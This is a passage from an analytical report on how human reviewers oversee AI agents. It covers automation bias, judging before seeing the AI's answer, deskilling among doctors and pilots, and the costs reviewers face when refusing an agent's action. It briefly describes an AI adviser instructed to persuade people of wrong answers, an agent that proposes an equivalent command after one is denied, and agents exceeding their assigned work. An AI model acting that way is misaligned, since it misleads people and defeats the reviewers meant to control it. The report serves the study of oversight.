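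| One standard deviation higher in | Effect of the AI's accuracy on the person's own (odds ratio) | Odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 2.81 | 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.69 | 0.37 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people with higher scores depended more on the AI, and a ratio below 1 means they depended on it less. People who consulted a faulty assistant adopted its answer in 73.2 per cent of cases and corrected it in 19.7 per cent, or odds of about 3.7 to 1. Applying the odds ratios to this figure gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 for someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, and about 16 to 1 for someone equally far above average in trust. These conversions are rough and probably exaggerate the difference in raw percentages, because the ratios come from models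 that allow separately for differences between people.

Trust looks like the strongest predictor by far, but people rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so someone who had just relied on the assistant for seven answers may have reported more trust for that reason. The intelligence result is also less useful than it looks, because intelligent people are better at these puzzles with or without an AI. They can correct a wrong answer without being any more inclined to question it.

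The evidence for need for cognition is weaker in the separate experiments than in the combined figures. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking consulted the assistant less often, but once they consulted it, they followed its wrong answers about as often as everyone else. In the second, neither need for cognition nor intelligence predicted who followed the AI. This is a problem for anyone hiring reviewers, because reviewers are given the agent's work and can't choose whether to consult it.

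#### Studies that agree and disagree

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested whether people who enjoy thinking use AI less. They gave 498 Americans four simple tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56, with a chatbot available. People used it on 47 per cent of the tasks, although a separate group had predicted 33 per cent. Enjoyment of thinking, known as need for cognition, did not predict who used the chatbot, but a favourable attitude to AI did. In a later experiment, people who had to do two tasks with the chatbot then chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had done the first two unaided. These results concern whether people turn to an AI and provide little evidence about whether they question its answers.

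*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a reviewer's situation. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about science, logic and general knowledge and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. The adviser was usually an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

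Here, need for cognition did predict who resisted the adviser. Over the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on it were about 3.9 percentage points less likely to end up agreeing with the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who dislike effortful thinking were less willing to work through the adviser's long, fluent arguments. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

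This advantage is real but small. If an employer hired only from the upper half of candidates on need for cognition, its new reviewers would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. On these figures, an AI would persuade them about 3 percentage points less often than it would people hired at random. Candidates who know what the questionnaire is for can also exaggerate how much they enjoy hard problems.

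Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and put deliberate errors into three of the five. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, judged the AI's work less accurately (odds ratio 0.72). Need for cognition was weakly associated with better accuracy.

The surprising result for open-mindedness may be a mistake. The experiment had four groups, three of which had to answer questions about the AI's plan before judging its work. The group that had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions was the most accurate in the raw figures but the least accurate in the statistical model that produced the odds ratio, and the order of all four groups was reversed. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two orders as consistent. Accuracy was also lower on tasks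 with errors than on those without in the raw figures, but higher in the model. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. In that case, open-minded people were the better reviewers, and people who enjoy thinking were slightly worse. Until someone checks the data, the study is poor evidence about either trait.

Attitude to AI is the most consistent predictor of how much people use and follow it, but an employer should not simply hire people who distrust AI. A trust questionnaire doesn't measure a person's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with low trust consulted the assistant less often, so they also got less help from it when it was right.

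### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

A working habit may help reviewers more than a trait. Judging first means reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which is any rule or software that makes people stop and think before they can continue. Ghosh and colleagues trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

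Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in a 2021 experiment. Ghosh and colleagues report that forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Explanations can backfire because people may take any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. But participants often found the most effective kinds of forcing frustrating or cumbersome, which matters because reviewers have to keep up the habit for months.

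The case for judging first is based on how anchoring works. A reviewer who writes an answer before seeing the AI's has a record of what they thought without its influence. They can then compare the two answers and look again if they differ.

To catch a bad action this way, the reviewer needs a correct answer of their own, and then has to keep it after seeing the AI's. If *p* is the chance of the first and *k* is the chance of the second, then

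catch rate = *p* × *k*

Judging first can raise *p*, because the reviewer does the thinking that they would otherwise have skipped. It does much less to guarantee *k*.

Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered first, so the results show how low *k* can be. In one experiment, the AI used the last conversation to argue for the wrong answer to a question the person had answered correctly and with high confidence. People who got no feedback on the earlier questions switched to the wrong answer 44 per cent of the time, so *k* was 0.56. With that *k*, a reviewer who works out the right answer 70 per cent of the time would catch only 39 per cent of bad actions. In another experiment, the last question was the one people were unsure about, and they switched 89 per cent of the time, though the AI was right in some of those cases.

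These figures come from an AI that was trying to persuade people, so they are probably close to a worst case. However, no group saw the AI's answer first, and such a group might have given in even more often. How the AI presented its answer made a large difference. When people had feedback and the AI had been right before, a conversation won them over 67 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a bare statement of its answer. So a reviewer who disagrees with an agent should be wary of settling the matter by asking it to explain itself, rather than by running a test or opening the original record, where the agent has no chance to argue.

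#### A trial in which judging first did not help

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally zero in the last block of cases. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent.

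One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

Only 48 physicians were divided between the groups, so the 13-point gap may be chance and doesn't establish that judging first does harm. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block. A physician who relied on the misleading cue would have formed a wrong opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and might have been slower to drop it after committing to it. The trial tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Still, if judging first were a strong remedy, it should have shown some benefit with an AI this bad.

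Few of the physicians recognised that the AI was failing, even though they corrected many of its individual errors. Only six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) volunteered that it had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, yet the physicians answered correctly more than half the time, which they could do only by rejecting its answer.

Jones and colleagues found something similar. In early conversations without feedback, the AI persuaded people 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood, so people noticed some of the bad arguments. But by the last conversation, they were no less likely to follow an AI that had always been wrong than one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to decide that the AI was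 unreliable.

#### What the recorded answers can show

An employer can use the answers reviewers give before seeing the AI's to detect a failing system, even when individual reviewers miss the failure. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, an unaided physician is right 80 per cent of the time, and the physician's errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the two will disagree on 26 per cent of cases. They will disagree on 44 per cent if the AI's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, and on 80 per cent if the AI is always wrong. Someone counting disagreements across a hospital would soon notice a change that large.

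The physicians' final answers would be a worse guide, because they have already moved towards the AI's. Judging first can be used this way even if reviewers later defer to the AI, as long as they write an honest first answer and someone else compares the records. According to Neely, the researchers who ran the heart-sound trial also favour monitoring by the organisation, since it can find patterns across thousands of decisions that no single reviewer sees.

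#### When the habit suits the work

Judging first suits decisions with short answers that a competent person can reach unaided, such as a diagnosis or the value of a claim. It works best when people and the AI make different mistakes. If the developer in the billing example had written the function first and made the AI's mistake of treating refunds like cancellations, the two versions would have matched, and the developer would have felt surer of a wrong answer.

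Judging first is impractical for long outputs. If a reviewer had to write 500 lines of code to check an agent's 500 lines, there would be no reason to use the agent. But the reviewer can decide in advance what the result has to do. For example, a developer can write down, before opening the agent's code, that a $40 charge and a $40 refund must total zero. The developer still makes an independent judgement before seeing the AI's answer, which is the part of the habit that counters anchoring, but no study described here has tested this version.

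Judging first is also hard to keep up over many small requests. A reviewer who must type an answer before each of 500 permission prompts will soon type anything to continue, and those answers are useless as a check or as data. An employer would do better to require reviewers to answer first only for actions that could do serious harm, or for a random sample of requests.

The reviewer also has to judge before seeing anyone else's judgment. If the agent's summary or a colleague's approval is visible above the box for the first answer, the reviewer already has an anchor before answering.

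#### Questions that make reviewers look again

Ghosh and colleagues tested a lighter kind of forcing for cases where judging first is impractical. Participants saw the AI's plan and draft, then answered short questions about the plan before giving feedback. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both.

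In the raw figures, people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. But no group was significantly more accurate than people who answered no questions. The only clear difference was between those who looked for assumptions and those who answered the what-if questions. Doing both was no better than looking for assumptions alone.

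Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so an employer who went by reviewers' preferences would have picked the questions with the worse results. A language model wrote the assumption questions in advance from the AI's plan. A reviewer who answers them is still relying on an AI to choose what to check, and may miss a problem that the plan left out.

### Training reviewers and showing them the AI's confidence

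Many employers would rather run a course on AI's weaknesses than change how people work, but there is little evidence that such courses make reviewers more independent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They compared physicians who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with physicians who received only correct ones. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model's advice. The trial therefore measures how far bad advice misleads trained physicians, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

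A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a "nudge" as an addition to training. A nudge is a change to the display that steers people without restricting them. The trial randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to assess six written cases with or without it. According to the registration by the sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, the nudge shows physicians the AI's general accuracy and colours each recommendation by the AI's confidence in it.

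The first part gives physicians a realistic starting level of trust. The second could help them focus their effort where it is most needed, but only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A confident error would appear in a reassuring colour, and physicians who had learned to rely on the colours might check it less than they would have without them.

Practice with feedback has better support than instruction alone. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, it was part of a combination that more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned to discount a bad adviser only when they found out whether their answers had been right. An employer could have reviewers decide old cases whose outcomes are known and show them the result immediately after each decision. This would teach them how often this particular AI is wrong,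 and on what kind of case, which a general course can't do.

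## Knowing the work well enough to see the error

Judging first helps only if the reviewer's own judgement is right. But reviewers can lose the knowledge they need to see an error, and some never gain it.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps people review a coding agent's work. In two of each participant's six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which is a fault that passes the checks.

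### Knowing what to test

Some silent defects were much harder to catch than others. Nine of the 12 people who met the billing error repaired it, but only one of 12 repaired an error in a function that merges overlapping classes in a room's timetable. The agent's code also merged classes that didn't overlap, if the second started exactly when the first ended. A class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single booking from 9 to 11.

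The mistake is one extra character, "<=" where the code needed "<". The function gives wrong results only for timetables with back-to-back classes, so a reviewer has to think of testing one. The 12 participants spent an average of nearly nine minutes on the task, longer than people spent on the billing task, so they had not just accepted the code without checking it.

Participants who rated themselves as more skilled in Python, the programming language used in the tasks, repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7 per cent, intermediates 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and one more repair would have raised the beginners' rate to 25 per cent. The correlation between skill and repairs was 0.34, though with only 36 participants the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.6.

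By contrast, people who often delegated multi-step work to an AI were no better at repairing the defects than people who rarely did. An employer choosing reviewers should therefore ask how well candidates know the work and give little weight to their experience with agents.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded how far participants got with each silent defect. Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. The table shows the share of silent defects for which participants reached each step.

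| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Repaired it, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Most of the failures came from participants who never tested a risk specific to the task. Participants tested such a risk in 40 of the 71 cases and repaired 26 of those defects. In the other 31 cases they repaired two. In many of those 31, they made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the function ignored capital letters, tried it, and found that the function failed.

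Participants checked equally often in both rounds, but recognised far more of the defects in the second. The repair rate rose by about 24 percentage points, roughly the same as the gap between beginners and intermediates. This is encouraging because an employer can provide feedback much faster than it can turn a beginner into an intermediate programmer. But some of the gain may have come from suspicion, as one participant said the first results made them think there might be a trap in the questions. Reviewers at work seldom learn which errors they missed unless someone plants errors deliberately.

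### Why confidence is a poor guide

An employer can't find the missed defects by asking reviewers how sure they are. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a silent defect. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Seeing their first results helped participants find defects but did not make their confidence more accurate.

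Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points higher on a five-point thoroughness scale for the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. So these ratings are useful for comparing a reviewer's work today with their usual work, but of little use for comparing two reviewers.

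Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, which explains some of the difference. But participants who repaired one also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62 per cent compared with 43 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives about 6.7 minutes without typing when they repaired the defect and 2.5 minutes when they missed it, so most of the extra time was not spent writing code. They may have spent it reading and thinking, though it could include time waiting for the agent.

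A minimum review time wouldn't necessarily help, because a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for can miss an error even with more time. The people who missed the timetable error spent plenty of time on it.

A recent failure may make reviewers look harder, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one correct task came in between. Overall, they repaired silent defects at almost the same rate after seeing a visible failure (40 per cent) as before seeing one (38.9 per cent).

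The contrast between 50 and 9 per cent remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but the 9 per cent figure comes from only six people. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because a rate of 40 per cent over these 35 cases means 14 repairs and the two groups contain only 13. If the missing repair belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 per cent. The result fits research in cockpits, where pilots often keep trusting automation after it fails, but it is too weak to base a review schedule on.

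### The shortcuts experienced developers take

Skilled reviewers don't apply their full knowledge to every change. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described four ways to avoid reading all of an agent's code. The best known is trusting code that passes its tests.

Some developers agreed on a plan with the agent and then checked the plan instead of the code. One said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking only the plan fails when the agent departs from it. Another developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Checking only the plan also fails when the plan is too general to contain the error. A plan to "process charges, refunds and cancellations" would look fine to anyone reviewing the billing code.

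People who rely on tests still need to know the work, but they need that knowledge earlier, when the tests are written. One developer argued that nobody would have to look at the code if people could guarantee the tests. Somebody would still have to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, or two back-to-back classes, and that takes the same knowledge as reviewing the code. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

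Developers also skimmed. One looked at the name and inputs of each function before submitting code, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Skimming can reveal that a piece is missing or doesn't belong, but not that a function with the right name contains a wrong comparison. Errors that survive automated checks are often of this kind.

The fourth shortcut is the most worrying, because developers trusted the agent when they knew least about the subject. One said they usually had to trust the model on details of an unfamiliar software library. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, "and they looked legit." But someone new to a language has little basis for telling correct code from code that only looks correct.

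One developer trusted answers more when two different agents gave similar ones. This is sensible to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, but if the request was ambiguous, both may have misread it in the same way.

The developers also found it hard to understand code they had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Each time the agent corrected something, they felt they had to review everything again because the fix might have changed other parts. Many therefore gave agents small tasks whose results they could test separately. This reduces how much a reviewer has to understand at once, but separate tests don't show whether the pieces work together.

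The interviews don't measure how many errors these shortcuts let through, because nobody checked the developers' work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews were held in the summer of 2025, when agents were much less capable. Developers now give agents longer tasks, so they are more tempted to take shortcuts, even though skimming is less adequate for reviewing that work.

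### When experience makes no difference

Radiology provides evidence against choosing reviewers by experience alone. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's help. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit. Radiologists who did worse without the AI did not consistently gain more from it.

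This result is compatible with the programming one, because knowledge could matter a great deal up to basic competence and much less beyond it. All the radiologists were qualified, while the programmers' skills ranged from writing simple scripts to writing complex programs. The two studies also measured different things. A radiologist's gain from AI depends on accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice, so an expert who rejects every error may still gain little because they needed little help.

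Years of experience are also a crude measure of knowledge. Someone with 20 years in a job may not have done a particular task unaided for the last five. An employer would learn more by testing candidates on the kind of error it wants them to catch.

### Whether experts lose skill when AI helps them

Reviewers can lose skills, and the best-known evidence that AI causes this comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days but not others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

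Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations done without AI. In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent. The difference was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

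#### Objections to the Polish study

The doctors examined different kinds of patients in the two periods, and no one had randomly assigned patients to the periods. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

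Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Zhou also thinks differences between the patients probably remained after the statistical adjustment. The doctors' detection rates were low to begin with, so the result may not apply to doctors in the United States, where the target is now 35 per cent.

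The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when the AI was on, less than the 28.4 per cent they had found before it was introduced. Randomised trials have found that this sort of AI raises detection, by about eight percentage points in a review that Zhou cites. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, their detection rate with the AI should have been higher. Something else, such as the patients or the pace of work, may have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit, because doctors who had got used to the AI did worse in the examinations without it.

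The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in the second period as in the first.

#### What happened when the AI was taken away

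In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
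| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain of four points disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

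Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If people soon recover after giving up the AI, they probably had not forgotten what an adenoma looks like, and may instead have got used to searching less. In an experiment that both teams cite, people's eyes moved over less of the image when an AI was marking growths for them.

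A modest fall of 11 to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a growth would fit the results from both countries, though the two teams counted different kinds of growth. For experienced doctors in Norway, the change in the odds of finding a polyp lay between a fall of 24 per cent and a rise of 12 per cent. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11 and 47 per cent.

A reviewer who checks an agent's work every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because the agent is never taken away for long. A loss therefore matters for that reviewer even if it would disappear after the AI was removed. But one disputed study is weak evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes evidence of this strength as a signal that needs further testing.

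Colonoscopy studies also conflict on which doctors benefit from AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of the same product the Norwegians used, found a significant gain among experts and none among less experienced doctors. The Norwegian result was the reverse, which supports the finding from radiology that experience doesn't reliably predict who benefits.

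### What pilots keep and what they forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have, and they forget some skills faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

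The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as reading the instruments and steering by hand, were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the route and prepares each step, only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and three descended too low. They made these errors because they lost track of where they were and what came next, even though they still knew how to operate the older navigation equipment.

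Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. A reviewer is in a similar position when an agent's checks have passed but the code is wrong. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter failed, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. The other five all strayed from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator failed, only nine pilots identified the problem.

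So a person can still notice that something is odd after losing the ability to work out what it is. For a code reviewer, diagnosing the fault matters more than any manual skill, and this evidence suggests it is also easier to forget.

The pilots whose minds wandered most made the most navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they think about something else. The correlation fits this, but it comes from only 16 people, and the researchers measured mind wandering in the same simulator sessions as the errors. Pilots who were distracted that day would have done badly even if their skills were intact. The study also included no pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much automation contributed to the errors.

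Hand-eye skills fade in pilots who rarely use them. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This may explain why seniority is a poor guide to who will review well. A senior developer who has written no billing code for two years may be less able to check it than a junior colleague who wrote some last week.

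People also tend not to notice when their skills decline. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but they flew all five manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. An employer therefore can't rely on reviewers to report that they are out of practice.

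### Never learning the skill in the first place

The doctors and pilots had all learned their work before automation took over part of it. Many junior developers now start out using AI, and some may never acquire the knowledge that a reviewer needs. An expert who is out of practice may need only a refresher, while someone who never learned to debug needs to be taught. A skill that was never learned is also harder to detect than one that has faded, because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

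*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers were given two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and then a quiz. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those who coded by hand averaged 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Someone who coded by hand would outscore someone who used the AI about 70 per cent of the time. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

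The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to a reviewer's. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports a likely reason. Engineers without the AI ran into three times as many errors while they worked, and many of those errors involved the features of Trio that the quiz covered. They had to find out what was wrong and fix it, so they got more debugging practice than the engineers who used the AI.

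The experiment comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and had no commercial reason to want this result. But it covered only one library, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Nobody knows whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio. People learning a tool on the job also have more reason to understand it than people in an experiment do.

#### Ways of using AI that spared learning

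Some engineers used the AI and still learned. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, InfoQ (2026) reports, while those who had it write the code for them scored below 40 per cent. Engineers who had the AI generate code and then checked that they understood it did best, averaging 86 per cent. They took 24 minutes on average, which saved no time compared with the typical engineer working by hand, who took about 23 minutes according to Engineer's Codex.

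Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned engineers to work with or without the AI, but those who had it chose how to use it. The ones who checked their understanding may have been more motivated or more able, and might have done well with any method. The AI group also had only 26 people, so few used each method. The advice to ask for explanations and then check them is plausible and easy to follow, but this experiment does not prove that it works.

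In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said that using AI meant trading depth of learning for speed. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had also stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because the AI answered such questions. They still asked about business rules and system design, which reviewers need to understand. But when basic questions go to the AI, senior colleagues lose a chance to find out what the juniors have misunderstood.

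Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) give some evidence in the other direction in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of colonoscopy training. They looked back at the later work of six doctors and found it was better among those who had trained with an AI. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, and the less experienced Norwegians kept no clear gain once their AI was gone. Still, the type of tool may matter, because an AI that marks a growth on the screen shows trainees what to look for and leaves them to examine it, while an agent that delivers finished code can leave them with nothing to do.

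### How much unaided practice is enough

The obvious remedy for lost skill is to do some of the work without the AI, as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators in 1983. No study described here has measured how much unaided practice a reviewer of AI needs. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

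The evidence gives only a rough idea of how long people can go without practice. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then didn't fly for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. A yearly refresher is therefore probably too rare for the thinking part of a job. Flying rules reflect the same difference, allowing pilots to fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but to fly by instruments, which demands more thought, after no more than six months.

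The Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations unaided after the AI was introduced, yet their detection rate fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill, doing about half their examinations unaided was not enough to prevent it. But those examinations were ordinary work rather than planned practice, and the doctors did not find out what they had missed. Feedback seems to be what helped the programmers in their second round.

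The content of the practice matters as well. The pilots who said they had at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and that pilots learn to recognise those and little else. A reviewer who keeps practising on the same ten faulty programs would have the same problem.

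If the AI does raise detection, unaided work also puts patients at risk, because those examined on the days without it are more likely to leave with an undetected adenoma. Practising on past cases or in a simulator avoids this, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer simulators can maintain pilots' thinking skills. Unaided work is less risky for software teams, since a developer who fixes a bug by hand usually uses up only some hours of the company's time.

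A team that reviews agents' code could have each reviewer regularly diagnose an unfamiliar fault without AI, and sometimes write a feature from start to finish. Diagnosis should come first because that skill faded in the pilots, and the engineers with AI failed to learn it. Alternating assisted and unassisted work may also restore attention, but the unassisted work maintains a skill only if it is hard enough to teach something. Nobody can say in advance whether once a week or once a month is enough, so the team should record how each reviewer does and schedule practice more often if the results get worse.

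## Who refuses once the error is seen

A reviewer who knows the work well enough to find an error still has to stop it. That step was easy for the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested, who repaired almost as many silent defects as they recognised. But rejecting the code delayed and offended no one, whereas refusing at work can do both, even when the reviewer is right.

### What a refusal costs the reviewer

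The most obvious drawback of refusing is that the task stops until someone sorts out the problem. The reviewer may also end up in an argument with the colleague who wanted the work done. The reviewer has to explain the refusal, and may take the blame if it turns out to be needless.

Reviewers may also have to refuse an agent more than once. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. They recommend that the software distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent that is denied one command can propose another with the same effect.

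These costs can make it rational for a reviewer to approve something they think may well be harmful. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's own judgement, that the action is bad. *B* is what approving a bad action would cost the reviewer personally, *N* is what a needless refusal would cost them, and *E* is the effort that every refusal takes. Refusing is the better choice for the reviewer when

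*p* × *B* > *E* + (1 − *p*) × *N*

which is the same as

*p* > (*E* + *N*) ÷ (*B* + *N*)

Suppose a bad approval would mean five hours of trouble for the reviewer, a needless refusal would mean two, and every refusal takes an hour to write up. The reviewer should refuse only if they are more than 43 per cent sure that the action is bad. But if their company loses $10,000 from a bad approval and $100 from a needless refusal, it would want them to refuse whenever they are more than 1 per cent sure. A reviewer who is 30 per cent sure will approve, and more training in spotting errors won't change that.

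Making refusal easier helps. If the write-up takes six minutes and nobody minds a needless refusal, the reviewer's threshold for refusing falls to 2 per cent, close to the company's. But if refusing took no effort and carried no penalty, the reviewer would do best to refuse at the slightest doubt, and the false refusal rate would rise sharply.

You can't tell from an approval log whether a reviewer missed an error or saw it and let it pass. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent did more than it was supposed to, a person had usually approved the action explicitly. Some of those people probably hadn't read the request, and others may have read it and decided it wasn't worth objecting to. An employer has to ask which happened, because the remedies are different.

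### Agreeable and conscientious people obeyed more

The best-known experiments on refusal are Stanley Milgram's, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks. Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, studied people who had taken part in a French version staged as the pilot of a television game show.

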